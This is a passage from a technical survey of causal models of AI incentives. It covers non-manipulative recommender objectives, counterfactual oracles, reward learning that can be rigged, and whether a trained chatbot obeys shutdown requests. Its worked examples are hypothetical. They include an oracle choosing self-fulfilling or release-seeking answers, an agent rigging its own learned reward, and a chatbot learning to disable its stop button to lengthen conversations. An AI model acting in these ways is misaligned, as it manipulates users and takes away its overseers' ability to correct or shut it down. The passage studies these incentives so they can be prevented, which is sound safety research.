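A recommender's action might divide in a similar way. Suppose the candidate action shows the user a video and a teaser for a series on the same topic, while the default shows a different video and no teaser. If the teaser affects clicks only by changing tastes, and the choice of video has no effect on tastes, the designer can test the candidate video without the teaser. The result for each user equals U(a, Z(ā)). The designer could then replace the range from 0.3 to 0.9 with a single figure, without assuming cross-world independence.

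Both conditions could be wrong, but further trials can reveal some errors. If users shown the candidate video without the teaser acquire the taste more often than users under the default, the video affects tastes. As with other missing arrows, equal rates would not prove that the video has no effect on them.

Another advantage of this approach, for preferences in particular, is that testing a video with and without a teaser does not require anyone to set a preference. The path-specific objective and the random-draw version both refer to U(a, z), the utility if somebody set the user's preferences to z, and it is unclear what that intervention would be. A message, a memory lapse and a change of friends could all produce the same preference but affect clicks differently.

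Splitting the action doesn't restore the original objective when that objective requires two versions of an intermediate state. Steen and Vansteelandt call the underlying requirement "edge consistency": each arrow leaving the action may carry only one value. Suppose that both the teaser and the video affect whether a user subscribes. The designer then can't use data from the two original actions to predict what the video would do on its own. The designer can still test the video without the teaser, but each user in the test makes only one decision about subscribing, in response to the video alone. The test therefore measures a well-defined effect of removing the teaser, not the value of an action with the user's tastes held at their default.

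With this substitute, non-manipulation means that the agent gets credit only for what it would earn with the manipulative part of its action removed. The designer has to decide which parts of the action are off limits, instead of which parts of the user. That may be easier for notifications, autoplay and teasers. It looks much harder for a chatbot, because the same sentence can answer a question and change the user's mind, and there may be no way to give the answer without that effect.

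### What counts as manipulation

These objectives remove a reason to manipulate the user, but none of them defines manipulation. Carroll and colleagues identify four elements used in definitions of it, and the path-specific objective relates to each differently.

The first is incentive, which they describe informally as a behaviour's tendency to increase reward during training. They distinguish removing an incentive, for example by limiting what the agent can do to people, from hiding it by having the agent optimise an inaccurate causal model. The path-specific objective hides the incentive. It also can't prevent manipulation that earns no reward, such as manipulative habits that a language model picks up by imitating human writing.

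A system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Carroll and colleagues suggest checking whether a system adapts its behaviour to keep its influence on a person when circumstances change. A recommender trained on the path-specific objective should not do this. Farquhar and colleagues therefore describe it as not intending to affect the delicate state, even though their simulated users' tastes kept drifting.

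Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Many definitions use it to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion. The path-specific objective does not account for covertness, so it treats an open argument and a hidden trick alike if both change Z. Covertness is hard to measure because people may be wrong about how a system works, and asking them whether it influenced them can prompt them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes a framework of incentives, intent and covertness for identifying purposefully manipulative techniques. It accepts covertness as a useful proxy but warns that relying on it can backfire.

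For the last element, harm, Carroll and colleagues cite a definition by which an action harms a person if that person would, on balance, have been better off without it. Like the path-specific objective, this counterfactual comparison needs a default. They also doubt that all manipulation is harmful. Making organ donation the default on a form greatly increases registrations because people tend not to change defaults. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, while others would say that bypassing people's judgement is itself a harm.

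Judged against these elements, the path-specific objective is too lenient in some cases, because it permits harmful side effects, and too strict in others. For example, if a pupil's beliefs counted as delicate state, a tutoring agent would get no credit for correcting the pupil's mistakes.

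## An oracle that predicts as if nobody will read its answer

An "oracle" is an agent that only answers questions, but it can still benefit from influencing people. If it is rewarded for accuracy, it can do well by giving forecasts that come true because people act on them. A "counterfactual oracle" is meant to lack this incentive, because it predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer.

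### A forecast that moves the price

Suppose traders ask an oracle what a share will cost next week. The price, F, will average 100 if nobody reads the answer. If traders read an answer a, the price will average 60 + 0.5a, because a high forecast leads them to buy. In potential-outcomes notation, F(blank) is the price if nobody reads an answer, and F(a) is the price if traders read the answer a.

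| Answer | Average price once traders read it | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 20 too low |
| 100 | 110 | 10 too low |
| 120 | 120 | None |
| 140 | 130 | 10 too high |

An ordinary oracle can arrive at 120 in two ways. If it models the traders' reaction, it can solve a = 60 + 0.5a. If it knows nothing about the reaction and repeats last week's price, its answers will go from 100 to 110, 115, 117.5 and so on towards 120. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on forecasts that affect their own outcomes, describes a similar cycle in which developers fit a model and deploying it changes the data. Researchers in this field look for models that work well under the conditions they create, which here means an answer of 120.

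The problem gets worse when several forecasts would be self-fulfilling. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a trusted oracle that predicts a share will be worthless in a week. The prediction bankrupts the company, and the oracle gets full reward for accuracy. In the price example, suppose that any forecast below 20 starts a panic that takes the price to 0. Both 0 and 120 are now self-fulfilling. If the price normally varies with a standard deviation of 10, the answer 120 has an expected squared error of 100. The answer 0 has no error, because a bankrupt company's share is reliably worth nothing. An oracle that minimised its error would therefore answer 0 and bankrupt the company.

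### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from a pessimistic assumption. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it, which would bring it the highest possible reward. Their procedure for making it safe is as follows:

1. Someone asks about a quantity that an automatic system can measure later, such as the price.
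2. The oracle answers.
3. With a small probability, a random device erases the answer before anyone sees it. This event is E.
4. If E happens, the automatic system waits for the outcome, scores the answer and ends the episode.
5. If E doesn't happen, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The oracle must not learn what the device does until it has answered. Otherwise it would have no reason to be accurate in the episodes where people read the answer.

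With squared error, the reward is −(F − a)² in erased episodes and 0 in all others. Its expected value is:

−P(E) × E[(F − a)² | E] = −P(E) × (Var(F | E) + (E[F | E] − a)²)

Nobody reads the answer a in an erased episode, so neither the variance nor the average of F given E depends on a. The factor P(E) changes the size of the reward but not which answer is best. The oracle therefore does best by answering a = E[F | E] = 100, which makes the last term zero. The same answer is best under any scoring rule that gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true average.

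The oracle gets no extra reward for an answer that would persuade readers to release the oracle or would bankrupt the company, because an answer can have these effects only if somebody reads it. This assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scorer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the procedure on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, company number i earned 26 − i. If people read it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after people read a forecast of 6. The network learned only from erased episodes, and its error fell to zero only in those episodes. Under the experiment's formula, even a perfect counterfactual oracle would have a mean squared error of about 19 when people read its forecasts.

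The oracle in the price example has the same fault by design. It answers 100, traders read the answer, and the price averages 110. This can be an advantage for warnings. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that if we ask an oracle about future risks, we want predictions that people then prevent from coming true.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth" oracle, picks from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. People read the answer before the outcome is known, so the oracle can still influence the outcome. If the list contains 100 and 120, it picks 120. If the list contains 50, 100 and 150, it picks 100, because the errors after traders read those answers would be 35, 10 and 15 respectively. A counterfactual oracle would pick 100 from either list. The low-bandwidth design suits cases like the second list, where reading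 the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

### One hypothetical world or two kinds of episode

Everitt and colleagues draw the counterfactual oracle as a twin network, with an actual copy and a hypothetical copy. People read the answer only in the actual copy, where it affects the state of the world. In every episode, the reward is calculated by comparing the answer with the hypothetical state. No path runs from the answer through the actual state to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual state.

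In their other 2019 paper, on intervention incentives, Everitt and colleagues represent random erasure with two ordinary diagrams. In "read mode" the reward is always 0, so no arrows lead to it. In "reward mode" nobody reads the answer, so no arrow leads from the answer to the world. In each mode, the oracle has either a reason to influence the world or the means to do so, but not both. A single diagram covering both modes would contain a path from the answer through the world to the reward, so the path criterion would indicate a possible incentive, even though no episode has all the arrows on that path.

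Both versions have the same best answer. The device erases at random, so E is independent of F(blank). By consistency, F equals F(blank) in an erased episode. So E[F | E] = E[F(blank)], a single-world quantity that anyone can sample by erasing answers.

A SWIG can also express this target by splitting the variable for what people see into its natural value, the oracle's answer, and its imposed value, the blank. The answer and F(blank) then appear on one graph, and a tester who records an answer before erasing it observes both. This is an experiment in layer 2.25. It also shows how often the answers people read would have been right if nobody had read them, because random erasure makes that rate the same for read and erased answers.

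The twin version is needed for a question about one answer that people read, given what happened next. Suppose the oracle answered 100, traders read it, and the price came out at 120. Would 100 have been right if nobody had read it? Suppose also that erased episodes end at 90, 100 or 110 equally often, and that episodes in which traders read "100" end at 100, 110 or 120 equally often. Here are two of the ways in which the prices could pair up:

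| Price after traders read "100" | Unread price, first pairing | Unread price, second pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 110 |
| 110 | 100 | 90 |
| 120 | 110 | 100 |

The answer would have been 10 too low under the first pairing, where reading always adds 10, and exactly right under the second. As with chatbots A and B, no experiment can show which pairing is correct. Twin networks, potential outcomes and SCMs can all express the question, but someone has to choose the pairing to answer it.

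Training doesn't need the pairing, because the best answer depends only on the average of F(blank). But a designer might want to score the episodes in which people read the answer, since they are far more common. She could estimate what the price would have been if nobody had read the answer by subtracting the traders' predicted reaction, which gives F + 40 − 0.5a. If traders actually push the price to 60 + 0.6a, this estimate averages 100 + 0.1a, and the oracle gets its best score by answering about 111. A small error in the model of the traders' reaction can therefore bring back a reward for influencing them. Random erasure avoids this problem because it doesn't use such a model.

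### Erasing the answer only in the plan

In Holtman's "counterfactual planning", erasure happens only in a model. The agent has two models. The learning model describes the agent's real situation, including how it learns from what it observes. The planning model is a deliberately altered version that the agent uses to work out what to do. For the oracle, the planning model is altered so that people always see a blank screen. The oracle finds the answer that best predicts the outcome in the planning model, then displays that answer on a real screen. It doesn't matter that the planning model is false, because Holtman uses these models to specify how an agent should work, not as theories about the world.

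With this design people can read every answer, but nobody ever observes what follows a blank screen. Suppose the oracle's records contain thousands of answers a between 90 and 130, and the prices fit 60 + 0.5a perfectly. The target, F(blank), is still a single-world quantity, but these records don't identify it. A learning system that treated a blank as an answer of 0 would predict 60 instead of 100, and there would be no erased episodes to expose the mistake.

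Holtman acknowledges the gap and notes that actually erasing some answers, as a special kind of exploration, fills it. He also suggests using past episodes in which people received an answer to a different question, because that answer told them as little about the current question as a blank would. This depends on the two questions being unrelated. If the current question is about a car maker's share price, for example, a forecast of steel prices could affect the outcome.

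Rubi and Johannes explain in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* why training an oracle on data from before it existed, when nobody could read its answers, is not enough to ensure that it predicts the unread price. The actual price and the unread price are equal in every training example, so training doesn't determine which one the oracle will predict once people start reading its answers. In the price example, an oracle that predicts the actual price would answer 120, and one that predicts the unread price would answer 100.

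### What people do when there is no answer

So far F(blank) has had a single value, but "nobody reads the answer" can describe several situations. Traders who expected a forecast and got a blank screen might carry on as usual, take fright, or look for a forecast elsewhere. Each possibility gives the oracle a different target:

| What happens in place of the answer | Oracle's answer | Price once traders read it |
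|---|---|---|
| Traders carry on as usual | 100 | 110 |
| The missing forecast alarms traders and the price falls to 90 | 90 | 105 |
| Traders see a simple forecaster that always answers 100 | 110 | 115 |
| Traders consult an ordinary oracle that answers 120 | 120 | 120 |

This is the problem of hidden versions of a treatment. Under an erasure procedure, the version is whatever people do when the device erases an answer, which may not be what the designers had in mind. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if doctors test the treatment even when they can't see the answer. If they would test it only after a favourable forecast, an erased episode would have no result to score.

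Rubi and Johannes consider other hypothetical worlds. In a world where this oracle doesn't exist, people would have a reason to build another one and ask it the same question. A world where nobody can build oracles avoids this problem, but it is so unlike ours that forecasts about it may be of little use for some purposes. It also can't supply training data, because no real question is ever settled there. They see more promise in replacing the oracle with a simple forecaster that gives fixed probabilities, as in the third row of the table. The oracle then gains nothing from its own influence, and its forecast describes a world closer to its readers' own.

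### A second oracle

If people respond to an erased answer by asking a second oracle, the first oracle's target changes. Let E1 and E2 be the erasures of the two answers. The first oracle's best answer is E[F | E1], but its users want E[F | E1, E2], the average price when nobody reads either answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against asking another oracle the same question after an erasure.

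The size of the error depends on how often the devices erase. Suppose two identical oracles each have a 10% chance of erasure, independently of each other. When the device erases the first answer, traders still read the second in 90% of cases. If both oracles answer a, then a must satisfy:

a = 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (60 + 0.5a)

The solution is about 116. With a 1% chance of erasure, it is 119.6, almost the same as the self-fulfilling 120. When erasure is rarer, users lose fewer answers, but two counterfactual oracles also behave more like an ordinary one.

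If one random device erased both answers together, each oracle would answer 100 again. Another solution is to score an answer only when both devices erase, but if each erases 10% of the time, only one episode in a hundred is scored. Both solutions require the oracles' owners to cooperate. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as though nobody will see its answer, but expects people to see the other's. Only self-fulfilling answers are then stable, even though both companies have followed the procedure correctly.

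### Leaks and scarce evidence

A single oracle can interfere with itself in the same way. Rubi and Johannes expect that users whose answer is erased will ask again in different words. Suppose they do so after 30% of erasures, and traders read the new answer before the price settles. The oracle's best answer then rises from 100 to about 103.5. Answers to related questions can also reveal what the device erased. Designers would have to treat all questions on a topic as one episode, and erase all the answers or none, to prevent such leaks.

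The derivation of the best answer also assumes that the oracle gains nothing from later episodes. If training rewarded its total score over many weeks, the oracle could bankrupt the company with an answer that traders read today. The price would then be easy to predict, because it would be 0 in every later episode, including the erased ones. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle "myopic" if it considers each prediction in isolation. They think it plausible that many training procedures produce myopic oracles by default, but don't know how to make this more likely.

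Erasure also leaves little to learn from. The table shows how precisely 10,000 questions would determine the average unread price, if the prices are independent and have a standard deviation of 10:

| Erasure rate | Scored episodes | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.3 |
| 1% | 100 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3.2 |

Real questions differ from one another, so an oracle would need many more scored episodes than this. It would also have to wait for each outcome, which could take years. Armstrong and O'Rourke let one erasure cover many questions and reward the oracle with the sum of its scores. This helps less if the outcomes are correlated, as share prices often are. Users may also refuse to risk losing the answers they need most. If they exempt urgent questions from erasure, the oracle never gets a score on those questions, so its answers to them depend on how well it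 generalises from the others.

### Predictors that take their readers into account

Some later proposals let an oracle predict the effects of its own answers but try to remove any reward for those effects. One of them, *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), uses zero-sum competition between forecasters. If one forecaster's gain is always another's loss, making the price easier for everyone to predict benefits none of them.

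*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called Scientist AI. Its "Predictor" estimates how probable a statement is, given a fixed set of data. The Predictor's training has to be "consequence-invariant". According to *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, which is developing the system, this means that the training signal can't depend on the consequences of the Predictor's output. Training never rewards the Predictor for a forecast that came true because people read it.

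The Predictor can still predict what its answers would do, because it treats a released answer as an intervention. In the share price example, it would predict 100 if people see a blank, 110 under do(answer = 100) and 120 under do(answer = 120). All three are single-world quantities. A separate program decides which forecast to release. Bengio and colleagues' consistency condition requires a released answer to match the Predictor's forecast given that release, and only 120 meets it. In the version with the panic, 0 also meets it, so the program has to choose between 0 and 120 by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted risk of harm.

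The gap in this design's evidence is the opposite of the gap in Holtman's. The Predictor's data comes from before its release, so it includes no reactions to this Predictor's answers. Bengio and colleagues require future events to follow the same causal mechanisms as similar past events, and suggest adding small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes. But traders might trust the new system more than they trusted earlier forecasters. If the price after an answer a became 52 + 0.6a, an answer of 120 would lead to a price of 124, and the self-consistent answer would be 130.

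Consequence-invariance also doesn't guarantee that training produces a safe Predictor. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that it produces a dangerous one. The limit is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss, multiplied by the most that training could increase that share. They argue that both factors are small, but don't measure either.

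Heitzig objects to asking an oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer. Users who ask will learn the answer, so a forecast that assumes they won't describes the wrong world. He attributes the advice to ask only counterfactual questions partly to *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). He accepts that answers influence people, since that is why people ask for them, but he worries that an oracle able to choose among several self-fulfilling answers could use that choice to steer events.

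His solution is to report a set of values selected by a fixed rule. For the share price, the set is the interval from 100, the price if nobody reads the forecast, to 120, the value reached by repeatedly updating the forecast. If traders act on any single value in this interval, the average price also falls within it. For example, if they act on 100, the average price is 110. The interval excludes the bankruptcy forecast of 0, because updating from 100 never leads there.

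The starting point can determine which self-fulfilling forecasts the oracle's answer includes. In Heitzig's startup example, the probability of success is 0.4 without a forecast, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be self-fulfilling. The smallest set that meets his conditions contains 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9, because updating from 0.4 leads downwards. A variant that must include every self-fulfilling forecast gives the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9, which covers the optimistic forecasts but is much less informative for the founder. In both variants the set must contain the probability without a forecast, so Heitzig's oracle still needs an estimate of what would happen if nobody read its answer.

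## An agent that cannot steer what it learns to want

Many designers have an agent learn its reward function from people, because a hand-written one usually leaves something out. An agent that learns while it acts may get more reward by influencing what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares such an agent to a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Succeeding as a banker is easier, so that goal yields a reward of 10, while becoming a doctor yields 1. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing which parent to ask.

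### Two conditions on the learning process

A learning process, in this setting, is a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions once the history h is complete. The history is everything the agent did and saw in the episode. Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions:

- A process is unriggable if no policy shifts the expected learned reward function. In symbols, Σ_h P(h | π) × e(h) is the same for every policy π, where e(h) is the probability-weighted average of the reward functions the process might assign after h. This must hold from every point in the episode, given what the agent has seen so far.
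- A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, μ, and the history serves only as evidence about those facts. In symbols, P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

The first condition averages the reward functions themselves, not the reward that the agent earns. The child's case can fall on either side of both conditions, depending on what the parents would say:

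| What the parents would say | Learning process |
|---|---|
| The mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor" | Riggable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable |
| They always agree, and say "banker" half the time | Uninfluenceable |

If the parents always agree, the answer is settled before the child asks either one. If their answers are unrelated, each parent still says "banker" half the time, so the choice of parent doesn't change how often the answer is "banker" on average. But the parents then disagree in half of all families, and there the child's goal depends on which parent it asks.

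An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, because averaging P(μ | h) over the histories that a policy produces gives the prior probability P(μ), which is the same for every policy.

A riggable process can lead an agent to make a choice that is certain to be worse by every reward function it might learn. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child one point whatever its goal turns out to be. The child who knows both answers still asks her, because it ends up with 9 points instead of 1, even though asking her is the worse choice by either goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never makes such a choice, and that any riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

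### A coin toss and two policies

Suppose an agent chooses policy A or policy B, and someone then tosses a fair coin. Under A, the agent learns reward function 1 if the coin lands heads and reward function 2 if it lands tails. Under B, it learns reward function 2 on heads and reward function 1 on tails. L(A) and L(B) are the reward functions the agent would learn in a given episode under A and B, respectively.

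Under each policy, the agent learns each reward function half the time, so the process is unriggable. Yet if the coin would have landed the same way under either policy, the agent's choice changes what it learns in every episode. Armstrong and colleagues use a chess game to show how an agent can exploit this. A coin decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets one if its opponent wins. With or without the swap, the reward is for a white win half the time, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

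Unriggability is a single-world property. In the coin example it says that P(L(A) = 1) = P(L(B) = 1), and a tester can estimate both sides by assigning policies at random. Uninfluenceability says that L(A) = L(B) in each episode, which is a cross-world claim. Two ways of pairing the tosses agree with every result the tester could get:

| If the agent switched policy, the coin would land | In half of episodes | In the other half |
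|---|---|---|
| The same way | Heads: A teaches 1, B teaches 2 | Tails: A teaches 2, B teaches 1 |
| The opposite way | Heads under A, tails under B: both teach 1 | Tails under A, heads under B: both teach 2 |

With the second pairing, the process is uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, in a set of environments that produces the same observations with the same probabilities. An agent would therefore behave identically in both cases. This equivalence is possible because we are free to change how outcomes under different policies pair up, as the table does. The theorem doesn't show that the original agent has no influence over what it learns; the chess player, for example, still loses on purpose.

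The parents' answers have the same structure. A child who asks one parent hears "banker" half the time, whether the two parents' answers are unrelated or always the same, so anyone who sees only one answer per family can't tell the two cases apart.

Potential outcomes, SCMs and twin networks can all express L(A) = L(B). No SWIG contains both L(A) and L(B), although an analyst can assume they are equal by leaving the policy out of the label on L.

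The ambiguity disappears if the coin lands before the agent chooses and a tester can see it. The coin can't then depend on the choice, which rules out the second pairing. Among episodes with heads, A always teaches 1 and B never does:

P(L(A) = 1 | heads) = 1 and P(L(B) = 1 | heads) = 0

Both quantities involve only a single world, so assigning policies at random after the toss reveals the influence. If the agent can also see the coin, the process is riggable, because the expected reward function given heads then depends on the policy.

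Partial information also helps. Suppose the tester has a blurry photograph that shows the coin correctly 80% of the time. When it shows heads, A teaches 1 in 80% of episodes and B does so in 20%, so the agent's choice must matter in at least 60% of episodes and may matter in all of them. Even if A and B teach the same mixture whatever the photograph shows, the choice could still matter, because what each policy teaches could depend on some other fact that nobody recorded.

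### The reward function it would have learned

Armstrong and colleagues also give a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. Imagine telling a new agent to maximise whatever reward function someone will have written in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write its own. If we instead tell it to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope had we never switched it on, writing in the envelope achieves nothing. Formally, the designer picks a default policy, π₀, and the reward function in environment μ becomes the one that the original process would have taught under that policy:

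P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h)

They tested this on a small grid with the two parents, some money for a banker and a stethoscope for a doctor. Each step costs 0.1. The default policy goes straight to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. The table shows the value of the policies that the agents learned:

| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent, by its own learned standard | Ordinary agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
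|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always agree | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent can already predict the mother's answer, but it walks to her anyway because its reward function changes only when it hears the answer. In the second case, it avoids both parents. Without an answer, it gives each goal half weight, so it takes the money and counts a reward of 10 as 5.

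The counterfactual agent evaluates the outcomes of its actual policy using the reward function it would have learned under the default policy. Like the path-specific objective, this is a nested counterfactual, and the best policy can depend on how outcomes in the two worlds are correlated. If the parents always agree, the agent asks the father, who is closer, but if their answers are unrelated, it has to walk to the mother. An agent that hears one answer per episode can't find out which case it is in, so the designer has to specify how the parents' answers are related in the agent's prior beliefs. The designer also has to choose the default policy, and a default of asking the father would have made his answers the correct ones.

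Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process which people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. A correction has no effect on the counterfactual objective if people made it because of something the agent did and wouldn't have made it under the default policy. This is another drawback if people want to be able to redirect the agent.

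*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) proposes a different remedy for agents that can influence all of their feedback. Supervisors rate the agent's actions, and the training procedure collects these ratings so that any corruption in them is independent of the action being optimised. This removes the incentive to tamper and does not require working out what the agent would have learned under another policy.

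### Obedience before and after training

People's actions during training also change the agent's policy, which is a problem for all four formalisms. An intervention is supposed to leave every other mechanism unchanged, including the policy, but one that is in place throughout training may produce a different policy.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) therefore separates two types of intervention. Agents can take a "pre-policy" intervention into account when they choose their policies, but a "post-policy" intervention happens after they have chosen. The paper represents both with a mechanised graph, which gives every variable an extra parent. This parent stands for the variable's mechanism, the rule by which it depends on its other causes. A decision's mechanism is the agent's policy, and arrows from other mechanisms to the policy show what the agent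 adapts to.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) connects this to training. Intervening on a mechanism means making a change in every episode, so that the agent can learn from it, while intervening on an ordinary variable means making the change in a single episode after learning has finished. In the paper's example, a mouse runs left or right on ice and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right in 90% of episodes, so the mouse learns to run right and gets the cheese 70% of the time. If someone reverses the odds of where the cheese is for one episode, the trained mouse still runs right, and its chance of getting the cheese falls to 30%. If someone reverses them in every episode, the mouse learns to run left and its chance is 70% again.

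"The agent obeys do(H = 0)" can be read in the same two ways. Suppose a chatbot's reward is the length of the conversation in minutes, which is 10 if it keeps running and 2 if a user's request stops it. At the start, it can take one minute to disable the stop button. If users ask it to stop in a fraction p of training episodes, its reward averages 10 − 8p if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables it, so it learns to disable the button when p is above 1/8. Users make requests in 5% of episodes, so it learns to leave the button alone.

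| Reading | Formula | Requests in training | What the chatbot learns | Shutdown rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training | P(S = 0 \| do(H = 0)) | 5% of episodes | Leave the button alone | 100% |
| Before training | P(S = 0 \| do(M_H = "always ask")) | Every episode | Disable the button | 0% |

M_H is the mechanism that produces requests. The chatbot is perfectly obedient on the first reading and completely disobedient on the second. The opposite can also happen. A chatbot that has never seen a request might ignore one as meaningless text, but learn to obey if requests were common in training and ignoring them were penalized. Someone deciding whether to release a finished model needs the first reading, while the second matters to a developer considering regular shutdown drills during training.

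*Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes the same contrast in a simulated agent with an off switch. If operators never use the switch during training, disabling it only reduces the agent's reward. If they do use it during training, the agent eventually learns that going out of its way to disable the switch increases its reward in the long run.

Both readings are single-world, and all four languages can express them once the policy is a variable. We can write both as S(H = 0, Π = π), where π is the policy produced by ordinary training in one reading and by training with constant requests in the other. A graph without a policy variable can't distinguish the two readings.

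### Which learning algorithms adapt

How far the two verdicts differ depends on the learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyse agents whose supervisor sometimes replaces the action they chose with another. If a stop request works this way, replacing "continue" with "stop", their results give the following values for leaving the button alone:

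| Algorithm | Value of leaving the button alone | Disables the button if p is above one eighth? |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies, which search for the policy with the highest total reward | 10 − 8p | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the next action actually carried out | 10 − 8p | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the next action the policy chose | 10 | No |
| Q-learning | 10 | No |

Q-learning values a situation by the best action available next, as though the agent will be free to take it, so it learns what would be best if nobody ever interfered. The two versions of Sarsa, another standard algorithm, differ only in which action they use to update their estimates. With Q-learning, this chatbot would shut down on both readings.

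This result holds only for requests that replace the agent's action. A request that cut the power instead would change the environment, and a Q-learning agent would learn to account for that. Langlois and Everitt also point out that an agent that ignores changes to its actions won't learn to avoid damaging itself.

Other parts of the training set-up can matter too. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that can improve their performance by changing their own future inputs, for example by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. It found that adding meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how the system learns, can reveal a previously hidden incentive to do this. Q-learning also sometimes failed the paper's tests for this behaviour. Developers therefore can't assume that drills during training are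 harmless just because they use a particular algorithm.

### Arrows between mechanisms

Mechanised graphs also expose a gap in the path criterion for incentives. Everitt and colleagues proposed a recommender that is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. No path leads from the recommendation through the user's changed opinions to the reward, so under the criterion, the recommender has no incentive to change them.

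Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the model of the user came from. Developers often fit such models to past clicks, which users made after recommendations had already influenced them. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the fitted model would change, and so would the policy that training produces. The mechanised graph then has a path from the mechanism for opinions, through the mechanism for the reward, to the policy. Kenton and colleagues take this as a sign that the system is influencing its users in a goal-directed way. They suspect the original proposal was meant for a different kind of user model, one closer to path-specific objectives, but the ordinary diagram is the same for both kinds.

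They conclude that the path criterion is reliable only if no mechanism other than a policy depends on another mechanism. This is the autonomy assumption that SCMs rely on, and it can fail whenever one part of the system is fitted to data from another.

Kenton and colleagues use the same test of adaptation to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A policy no longer adapts once developers freeze it, so on this definition the agent is usually the training process together with the policy it produces, not the finished policy alone. A claim about how "the agent" would respond to constant requests is then naturally a claim about training.

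People adapt as well, which can leave a post-policy question without a single answer. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, half of all workers are hard-working and the rest are lazy. The only input to a firm's hiring system is whether an applicant went to university. A job is worth 5 to a worker, and university costs 1 for hard workers and 2 for lazy ones. In one equilibrium nobody goes to university, so the equilibrium doesn't determine whether the system would hire a graduate. If someone forces a worker to go without the firm's knowledge, the worker's expected payoff can be anywhere from −1.5 to 3.5. If the firm knows in advance that every worker will go, its best policy is to hire them all, and the expected payoff is 3.5.

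An intervention can also be known to some parties and not to others. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory to cover such cases. When a chatbot and its users both adapt, a programme of shutdown drills could be known to both, only to the chatbot, only to the users, or to neither, so "obeys do(H = 0)" has four readings.

Pre-policy questions about a particular episode are harder still. Suppose a chatbot ignored a request yesterday, and we ask whether it would have obeyed if its training had included constant requests. Hammond and colleagues identify two choices that the facts don't settle:

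- The first is how the agent's random draws carry over, as in the test that reruns a saved chatbot. They propose treating the draws under different policies as independent, so that yesterday's draws say nothing about what the other policy would have done.
- The second is which policies carry over, if several were rational. One option is to work out every policy afresh after the intervention. Another is to keep every policy that the intervention can't have affected, which retains more of the evidence from yesterday. Hammond and colleagues use the first option for simplicity.

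To answer this question with a twin network, the modeller must therefore also decide how to link the two copies of the agent's random draws and whether to link the two copies of each policy.

### Episodes that train later episodes

Mechanised graphs treat training as finished before the episode of interest begins. But many systems keep learning after release, so their episodes interfere with each other.

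Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, sets out potential outcomes for recommenders that learn in this way. Each period's model depends on the previous period's model and data, and each user's outcome depends on the current model and that user's treatment. For the chatbot, S(0) has to become S(0, training history). With 1,000 earlier episodes, each with or without a request, there are 2^1000 possible histories. In the stop button example, these reduce to two kinds, those with requests in more than one eighth of episodes and the rest, but an analyst has to know the learning rule to group them this way.

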